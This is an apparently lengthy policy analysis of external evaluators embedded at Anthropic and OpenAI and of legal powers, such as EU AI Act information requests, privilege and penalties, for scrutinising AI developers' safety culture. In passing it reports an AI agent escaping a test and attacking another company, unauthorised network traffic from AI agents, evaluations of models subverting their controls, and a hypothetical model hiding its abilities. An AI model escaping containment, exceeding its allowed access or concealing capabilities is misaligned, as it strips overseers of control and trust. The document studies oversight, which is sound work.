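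METR also published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic, which had reported that the risk from its July models automating AI research was low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. Publishing this disagreement is a better test of the arrangement than written terms that give the company no veto, though a company can probably tolerate a dispute about a threshold more easily than an account of managers ignoring their staff.

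### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Each has its own assignment:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
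- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding some results.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks.

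The table sets out the main terms of the three arrangements whose conditions are best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | A team on site for six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Internal tools, almost as widely as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
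| Staff | About 15 interviews for the assessment published in November | Approved employees; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with others | No staff interviews among the announced terms |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
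| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Restrictions on using what employees say | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The restrictions on Apollo's conversations matter most for assessing OpenAI's culture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms, under which Apollo cannot publish information based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a tester told Apollo that her manager had discouraged her from reporting a bad result, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI confirmed the criticism of itself or Apollo could establish it another way. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

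NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, they have to involve the company before a substantive conversation, so that conversation may never happen. This rule helps a company protect secrets, and the confirmation requirement guards against publishing office gossip as fact. But together the two rules would discourage the people a culture assessor most wants to meet from coming forward.

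Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, the restrictions on Apollo were drawing more criticism. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Nightingale researchers' warning that the limits could stop Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

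Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but he argues that they fall short of Altman's stronger promise. According to Anthropic's summary, companies that signed the accord pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could honour that pledge by letting six people use its internal tools for years or by hiring an auditor for a few weeks, so the accord helps to explain why both companies now have evaluators, but not why Anthropic's have much more access.

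### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom US agencies station at large banks. The comparison works well for daily contact with staff, because an evaluator who shares an office with engineers can also notice changes and ask about them immediately.

An incident at OpenAI shows where the comparison fails. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A culture assessor would want to know whom those engineers told and whether anybody encouraged them to keep looking. A bank examiner could call for the records and question the engineers under oath. An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic could probably find the relevant messages, but the engineers would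 be free to refuse an interview. Apollo's team at OpenAI could not search Slack and would have to involve the company before discussing the incident with an engineer not on the approved list.

Bank examiners and embedded evaluators also differ in what they can do with their findings. If a bank examiner finds that managers dismissed the warning, her agency can lower the bank's rating and order it to change. Embedded evaluators have no such authority, but they can tell the public what they found. American bank examiners generally may not, because their findings are confidential by law. NPR notes that METR's report on Anthropic alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation.

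### Are embedded evaluators independent enough?

Apollo Research argues that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators, and the work described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports this fairly well. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, and whether models have tried to do this while OpenAI used them internally. An outsider who can only prompt the finished model cannot answer either question, because the evidence is in training data and internal records.

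Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that outsiders can learn a lot this way, but argue that it falls short of control because evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". They also ask whether evaluators are independent. In their view, an evaluator can work in the company's building and still be independent, as long as the company neither pays it nor has authority over it.

Neither METR nor Transluce takes fees for this work, and METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. However, METR uses free tokens from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would hurt it. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the companies they assess.

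Evaluators depend on companies more strongly for access than for money. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it doesn't need the company's money. METR has been unusually frank about this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, acknowledges that METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author drops weak claims. But a claim that seems weak and marginal in a report on models, such as a remark that a team seemed afraid of its manager, may be what a culture assessor needs to follow up.

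OpenAI's pilots also end within months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI will decide how much access to offer just after reading Transluce's first report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators permanent access, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic might not keep that promise under a new chief executive or if it ran short of money, and METR would have little protection unless its contract made access difficult to withdraw.

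The critics are right about authority, but evaluators may be the wrong people to hold it. An evaluator who could stop a launch would share responsibility for every launch she allowed, and might then be reluctant to admit that she had missed something. It may be better for her to find problems and for somebody else to act on them. Transluce's agreement partly separates these roles. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release, and Transluce can take complaints about access directly to the same committee. However, the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment.

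Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with voluntary steps. Companies would first publish who can stop a decision, then contracts would give an outsider that power, and finally laws would make the arrangement last. They point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later. That history is encouraging, but AI developers may not follow the same path, particularly if evaluators' reports start to cost them money.

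### What contracts offer a culture assessor

For now, a contract can give an evaluator access that the AI Office cannot get. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices, and OpenAI has given assessors access to unreleased models, which the AI Act may not cover. Evaluators can also speak to staff soon after a decision is made. Before the current arrangements, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for METR's 2025 review of the company's pilot risk report.

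None of the published assignments covers how managers treat people who object to a launch. The assessors are mainly specialists in models, and 15 interviews about the speed of research fall far short of the Commonwealth Bank inquiry. But a company could widen an assignment without waiting for legislation. It could let an evaluator choose employees at random to interview, survey the safety teams, and follow one disputed release from the first test to the final decision. It would also need to relax any rule that bars the evaluator from publishing employees' remarks without the company's confirmation.

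Evaluators who rely on contracts can review only the companies that agree to sign one. This is a serious limitation if the developers with the weakest cultures are also the least willing to invite outsiders in, and only a statute can impose the same scrutiny on all of them. A statute can also punish a manager who lies to an assessor and protect an employee who breaks a promise of confidentiality to answer a question. An evaluator who has only a contract can respond to a lie by disclosing it publicly or suing for breach, but either might end the relationship with the developer.

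The AI Office may be able to combine the two approaches. It has already asked developers what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations. OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication, so the office could use Article 91 to request the unredacted version if it needed the report to assess compliance. Officials would then see evidence that the contract keeps from the public. But companies that expected this might show evaluators less, or ask them to give their most serious criticisms orally.

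## Legal limits on compulsion and penalties for refusal

A developer that refuses to answer the AI Office risks a large fine, which an embedded evaluator cannot impose. But the office can compel answers only on matters within the AI Act, and companies and their staff have rights that limit what any regulator can demand. The most pressing dispute is over whether the Act covers internal tests, because the incidents that prompted the office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic happened during such tests.

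### Does the AI Act cover internal tests?

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of business. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, which can include the company's own use in the EU.

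Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. The AI Act's text gives this view considerable support. Under Recital 25, even research aimed at a product is exempt until the product is in use or on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that it has no duties over such a model, so the office has no compliance to assess and no basis for a request under Article 91.

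The Commission's best answer is that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU. Their duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, and an AI agent that escapes a test and attacks another company is evidence of both. If the agent's model was already on sale, the company was not testing it before release, so Article 2(8) offers little protection.

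The Act is harder to apply to models that a company never releases, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may still cover them. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, explains how the Act could cover a model before its release. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers usually have to do this before their staff can get much work out of a model, because the model needs tools and permissions. So if a developer gave its engineers in Dublin an unreleased coding agent, the model inside it could come under the Act. The argument would be weaker if only engineers in California used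 the agent, because the definition of putting into service refers to use in the EU.

The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that the Act generally does not apply to models that companies use only internally, as long as those models are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. A developer that relies on a model to build its next product might fail the first condition. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal use.

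The exemption for scientific research is probably too narrow to help much. Pistillo compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and has a separate category for research to develop products. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while using a model to make commercial training more efficient would be product research. Pistillo admits the comparison is imperfect, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

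Even Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a company starts using a model internally. Whether the exemption covers OpenAI's research model may therefore depend on whether staff were already using it for ordinary work when it escaped. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this probably would not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

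The European Commission has said it will prioritize guidance on both exemptions. Until a court decides, officials have a stronger legal basis for asking how an incident changed the risk assessment of a model already on sale than for demanding engineers' messages about an unreleased model, although those messages would reveal more about the company's culture.

Companies may also become less willing to report incidents as their lawyers study the exemptions. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office and the public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

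### Finding out whether the law applies

Officials may be unable to settle an argument about scope without information that only the company has. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this problem as circular, because a regulator needs to know what a model can do and how a company uses it to establish jurisdiction, but cannot demand those facts until it has jurisdiction. For example, if the AI Office asked for logs showing whether employees used a research model for ordinary work, the developer could refuse on the grounds that the Act does not cover research models, even though the logs might show that the Act covers this one.

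The problem is less serious with a company like OpenAI, which the office can already question about its released models, than it would be with a developer that kept all its models for its own use. Kwon and Casper point out that public release produces user reports, independent research and press coverage, so regulators learn something even about a secretive company. A model used only inside the company produces none of these, and officials may not know there is anything to ask about.

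New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements identifying themselves, though developers need not list their internal models. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk. The duty can arise before training ends, but it applies only to general-purpose AI models as the Act defines them, so a company could use the research exemption to argue that it had nothing to report.

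American courts can enforce a subpoena before deciding whether the underlying law applies. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe manufacturer refused to give the labour secretary payroll records from some of its plants, arguing that the law did not cover those plants. The Supreme Court enforced the subpoena and let the secretary investigate that question first. An American AI regulator with subpoena power could probably demand a developer's usage logs on the same basis.

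The AI Office could make a similar argument, because it must find out whether a duty applies to a company before it can assess the company's compliance. No EU court has considered this argument under Article 91.

### Staff and records in the United States

The Commission cannot send officials to California to obtain information, so to make an American company comply, it has to rely on what the company could lose in Europe.

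Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years, cooperate with the AI Office and, on request, supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance. The office can write to the representative instead of the provider, but the representative may be a law firm or a small subsidiary that has never seen the developer's internal messages. Article 101 allows fines on providers and does not mention their representatives.

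If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must give up the role and immediately tell the AI Office why. If it resigned because the developer repeatedly refused to give it a safety report, for example, officials would learn about a report they might not have known to request. An independent firm is more likely to resign and explain why to the AI Office than the developer's own subsidiary is.

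The Commission could also ask an American court to help it obtain evidence. A federal statute, section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, lets judges order people in their district to testify or produce documents for a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the statute could apply to a competition case before the European Commission. So in principle, a judge in San Francisco could order an engineer there to give evidence for a case under the AI Act.

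The judge could also refuse. Courts consider whether a request is an attempt to avoid limits in the foreign authority's own law, and a developer would point out that the AI Act does not let the Commission interview anybody about a model. The US government might also object. The Commission would have a better chance with documents, which it can already demand.

If a developer does not pay a fine, the European Commission can enforce it against the developer's assets in the EU. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission normally has five years to do so after the decision becomes final. American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, so the threat of a fine works best against a company with large European sales and has little effect on one that is ready to leave the market.

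A future British regulator would face similar problems obtaining overseas records. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel KBR, an American company with no business of its own in Britain, to hand over documents it kept abroad, because Parliament had not clearly given the office that power. A British AI law would need to grant such a power explicitly. The regulator would have less difficulty with Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

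### Legal privilege

Legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers, may allow a company to withhold some of the best evidence about its culture, even when the regulator clearly has jurisdiction. Lawyers often lead a company's internal review after a serious incident, and their interview notes may record who noticed the problem, whom they told and why nobody acted.

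In the US, attorney-client privilege can protect much of what a developer's employees tell its lawyers. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover employees at any level when they speak to in-house or outside lawyers to help the company get legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so an official could ask an engineer what she saw but not what she told the lawyer. An official without the power to interview her would have to look for the facts in other records.

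EU competition law protects fewer communications with lawyers. Under *AM&S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a company can withhold communications with an independent lawyer qualified in the European Economic Area if they concern its rights of defence, but not communications with its in-house lawyers. If the courts applied this rule to the AI Act, the Commission might be able to demand a memo written by an American developer's general counsel that would be privileged in California.

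Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation mentions privilege, so officials and companies would have to argue about it case by case. Luchtman and Vervaele explain that in competition cases, a company can take a claim of privilege to a hearing officer, who can give an opinion on it. Officials do not read the disputed document until the Commission has ruled on the claim and the company has had a chance to go to court. The AI Office could adopt the same practice, but its procedural rules do not require it to.

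Most US federal courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider, such as a regulator, loses the right to withhold it from others, including people who are suing the company. Congress removed this risk for banks. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, anyone who submits information to a bank supervisor in the course of supervision keeps any privilege against everyone else. A bank can therefore let an examiner read its lawyers' report on a failed risk model and still withhold the report from shareholders who sue.

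AI developers have no such rule of their own, so a developer that wants to be open with California's Office of Emergency Services has good reason to leave out its lawyers' findings. New York may be different, because section 1828(x) preserves privilege in material that "any person" submits to a state bank supervisor for any purpose in a regulatory process. New York's Department of Financial Services is such a supervisor, so a developer could argue that the section covers what it files with the department under the RAISE Act. A court might well reject that argument on the ground that Congress was thinking of banks, and relying on it would be risky until it has been tested.

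The same uncertainty affects embedded evaluators. A company that shares its lawyers' account of an incident with METR or Apollo Research may also have to give it to opponents in court. That risk is a legitimate reason to withhold the account, but it also lets a company keep an embarrassing review secret by asking a lawyer to run it.

### Self-incrimination

EU law also limits what officials can make a company admit. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement. But the Commission cannot force a company to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, because it has to prove the infringement itself.

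If the same principle applied to the AI Act, the AI Office could ask when an engineer first reported missing logs and require the company to hand over her message, but it could not make the company say whether it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. This limit should matter little to someone assessing the company's culture, because dates, names and messages are more useful than an admission drafted by lawyers. A question about why managers ignored a warning is harder to classify, and a company might refuse to answer it.

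Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. Italy's markets regulator fined a man €50,000 for declining to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that people may stay silent if their answers could establish that they committed an offence carrying criminal or similarly punitive penalties. This right does not excuse refusing to attend a hearing or deliberately delaying it.

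An engineer at an AI developer would rarely expose herself to a penalty under the AI Act by answering questions, because the Act's fines for breaches of the rules on models fall on the company. If lawmakers gave the AI Office a power to interview her, she probably could not refuse every question merely because her answers might hurt her employer. A law that made executives personally liable for safety failures would give them more reason to take care, but it would also give them stronger grounds for refusing to answer questions about what went wrong.

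Under British financial law, investigators can generally compel answers, but section 174 of the Financial Services and Markets Act stops prosecutors from using compelled statements against the person who made them in most criminal trials. This rule suits an inquiry into culture better than a right to silence, because the regulator learns what happened even if it cannot use the answer to punish the speaker.

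American companies cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. Their employees can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them personally. But in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if the records incriminate that person.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

The US Constitution gives agencies broad power to demand information in writing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier order. An agency's demand is valid if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need to suspect a violation, and even "official curiosity" can be enough. The California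 Supreme Court followed this approach in *Brovelli*.

Congress or a state could let a regulator ask every large developer each year for the minutes of its release decisions. A demand for all messages about safety since the company's founding would be easier to challenge as too broad.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses against unreasonable searches, so officials normally need a warrant to inspect private premises. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a yard that dismantled cars, allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search.

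In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court read the exception for closely regulated industries narrowly, saying it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car scrapyard. It struck down a city rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing punishment for refusing it.

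It is uncertain whether frontier AI would qualify as a fifth closely regulated industry. The court noted that hotels pose no inherent and significant risk to public welfare, and a state could argue that the most capable AI models do pose such a risk. But the state laws on frontier AI are new and mostly concern disclosure, so it would be hard to call the industry closely regulated today.

A legislature could avoid the problem by letting inspectors apply for a warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), they can get one for a routine safety inspection without suspecting a violation, provided they chose the business under a neutral plan. An AI regulator could visit each developer's safety team once a year on this basis. The visits could still be a surprise, since a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. EU law is more permissive. Luchtman and Vervaele note that the Court of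 Justice does not require a judge's approval before competition officials inspect a company's premises, partly because the company can challenge the inspection afterwards.

The First Amendment can also limit what the government makes a company say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court reasoned that the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Courts are more tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products and services.

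A law requiring each developer to publish an essay on whether its leaders welcome dissent would invite a legal challenge. A confidential request for existing survey results would be much safer legally, as would a question about how many employees tried to stop a launch last year. These demands would also be more informative, because a company can describe its culture favorably whatever that culture is like.

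### Penalties for refusing or misleading

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum is the same whether the provider breaks its safety duties, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model.

Using the same maximum fine for all of these removes the incentive to lie that a lower fine for lying would create. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover for running a cartel but only 1% for misleading investigators, so a guilty company might prefer to be fined for misleading them. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for either a safety failure or misleading investigators about it.

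The AI Office has weaker penalties for misleading answers about AI systems, such as chatbots. Article 75a, added by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the office issue either simple requests, which a company may ignore, or binding decisions, much as the Commission can under the Digital Services Act. Article 99(5) caps the fine for misleading the office at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. The office can also recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement when a company has broken the rules.

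The European Central Bank (ECB) can fine a bank up to 10% of its turnover, or twice what it gained from the breach, for disobeying an ECB decision. Luchtman and Vervaele note that obstructing an investigation or inspection counts as disobedience. The ECB can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of the bank's average daily turnover until it complies, for up to six months.

Daily penalty payments are useful because a regulator usually wants the document more than the money, but Article 101 of the AI Act provides only for fines. The implementing regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on time limits, but a procedural regulation cannot create a penalty that the Act lacks. The Commission must also give the company time to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. A developer about to launch a model could therefore refuse a request, release the model and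 contest the refusal for months.

Each new request or invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, so a developer could not simply wait for the case to expire. The final limit is normally ten years, not counting time spent in court.

In Britain, people who obstruct an investigation under the Financial Services and Markets Act can go to prison. Under section 177, if someone refuses to cooperate without a reasonable excuse, a court can treat them as if they were in contempt of court. If a company refuses, the court can do the same to its directors. Knowingly or recklessly giving investigators false information carries a maximum sentence of two years, as does hiding or destroying documents that the person knows an investigation may need. In the United States, corruptly obstructing a federal bank examination can carry a sentence of up to five years.

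| Regime | Maximum penalty for refusing | Maximum penalty for misleading | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same | The provider |
| AI Act, systems | None for a simple request | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | The company |
| European Central Bank | 10% of turnover or twice the gain, plus daily payments | 10% of turnover or twice the gain | The bank |
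| UK financial investigations | Punishment as for contempt of court | Two years in prison, a fine or both | Companies, directors and other individuals |
| US federal bank examinations | Civil penalties and court orders | Five years in prison for corrupt obstruction | Banks and individuals |

If a manager at an AI developer deletes a tester's warning from the file before the company's lawyers answer the AI Office, the lawyers may send an incomplete answer in good faith. The Commission could fine the company if the company had been negligent, but the EU AI Act provides no penalty for the manager. A manager who did the same at a British bank under investigation could be prosecuted.

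Personal liability also makes it harder to study a company's culture, because it gives even innocent staff another reason to be guarded. The British offences are fairly narrow, covering lying, hiding evidence and refusing to cooperate. A tester who honestly told investigators that she had been too nervous to object to a launch would not commit any of them.

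## Proposals for wider supervisory powers over AI developers

Most of the gaps in the AI Office's powers are statutory, so lawmakers could fill them. For instance, they could let officials question a tester at an AI developer or attend the meeting at which executives approve a release, as some researchers have proposed. Politicians in the United States and the UK have mostly proposed powers to test models and stop the dangerous ones.

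### Making supervision a condition of development

Wills proposes a statute that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervised developers would file regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Officials could request more information about any system or practice that worried them, read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level.

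Developers do not need a licence from the AI Office. Under Wills's scheme, however, the ban means that a developer could lose the right to train its next model if it refused to let its staff speak to officials. Officials could also delay a release or order changes to a system, and would revoke a licence only in extreme cases.

Under this trigger, training a large model would bring a company under supervision whether or not it sold the model, which would avoid much of the European argument over research models. Wills expects supervisors to learn about new capabilities before the public does and to see how developers use AI in their own work.

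*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) recommends supervising an industry only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the regulatory objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The first condition is debatable for AI safety in general, since the state reporting laws are new and Illinois's audits have not begun. It is easier to meet for safety culture, because reports and model tests reveal little about it.

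A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each leading developer its own permanent team of officials. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A similar team at an AI developer would receive frequent reports, perhaps including data sent automatically by the company's monitoring systems, and would regularly meet people from directors to specialists. It would occasionally examine one subject in depth, for example by repeating a surprising safety test. It could ask for any evidence that the company's safety staff rely on or ought to rely on.

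This is the only proposal considered here that expressly calls for officials to understand a company's internal culture. The team would have time to learn who influences decisions and could ask a manager how she came to accept a borderline test result. It could work from its own offices, as British bank supervisors generally do.

Financial firms also have to keep their employees' business messages on systems that supervisors can search. A similar rule for AI developers would create a duty to preserve records, which Article 91 of the AI Act does not.

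### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law can also reach a developer's governance by changing what brings the developer under regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever models they build. Their illustrative threshold is $1 billion spent on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or planned for the current one. They would exclude companies that make narrow tools, such as software for processing insurance claims.

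They object to thresholds based on computing power because a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used as its threshold. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

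Some risks also have little to do with a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that secretly abolishes an important internal safeguard. If the safeguard was a committee that could delay launches, abolishing it would not change the company's models, so a law that dealt only with models would not cover it.

A spending threshold has another advantage over the state laws, whose main duties depend partly on revenue. A developer that used its models only internally might have no revenue, but it would still spend a great deal to build them.

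Ball and Ramakrishnan say whom they would regulate but leave open what officials could demand. They describe a range of options without endorsing any, though they think some transparency is warranted. Under the lighter options, developers would regularly disclose major new capabilities, dangerous tendencies and the tests used to look for them. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for risky decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

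The middle options deal directly with governance, but someone would still need to check how they worked in practice, because a company can leave the post of chief risk officer vacant, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This is convincing, but they admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies.

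### Federal proposals in the United States

The US government has tried compulsory reporting before. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training activities, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports and answers to follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

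The order used only part of the power available under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which also allowed a president to inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Those powers could have covered a developer's offices and staff if the information was needed to administer the act.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give officials much deeper access to models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and supply what it needed, including a system's code, training data and weights. A company that released a system without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, though the system would not have to pass the tests.

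The bill would not give the department power to interview staff, and the materials it lists concern the system and how the company trained it. Suppose a developer's testers ask for two more weeks to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities, but an executive refuses and releases it on schedule. The department's officials could use the weights to repeat the tests and might find that the model was hiding abilities. One of Wills's supervisors could have attended the meeting where the executive refused, and could later ask the testers whether they would object again. The supervisor would learn less than the department about this model, but more about how the company will treat the next warning.

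Press accounts of the 2026 House and Senate drafts, which would override state AI laws, also focus on risks and models. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Proposals in the UK

British politicians have debated new powers intensively since September. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of those that pose unacceptable risks. The new regulator would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing.

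The committee would require advance approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm, including by evading human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

Prior approval can be a strong way to get information, because a company that wants approval has good reason to answer questions. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly worried about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticises developers for passing liability to the businesses that use their systems. An official who approved systems with these concerns in mind would want to know whether a hiring tool was biased, but might never ask how the developer's staff resolve disagreements about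 a launch. The powers the committee listed when it published the report did not include interviews.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed frontier development more closely in November. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, controls on how developers train models and use them internally, and a power to stop them. Only the gap on whistleblowers directly concerns developers' staff.

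*Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) outlines Conservative peer Lord Holmes's own bill, under which a statutory AI Authority would coordinate existing regulators, identify gaps and monitor systemic risks. The bill would also require businesses that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible officer and let accredited outsiders audit their processes. These audits could cover governance, but bills like this rarely pass without the government's support.

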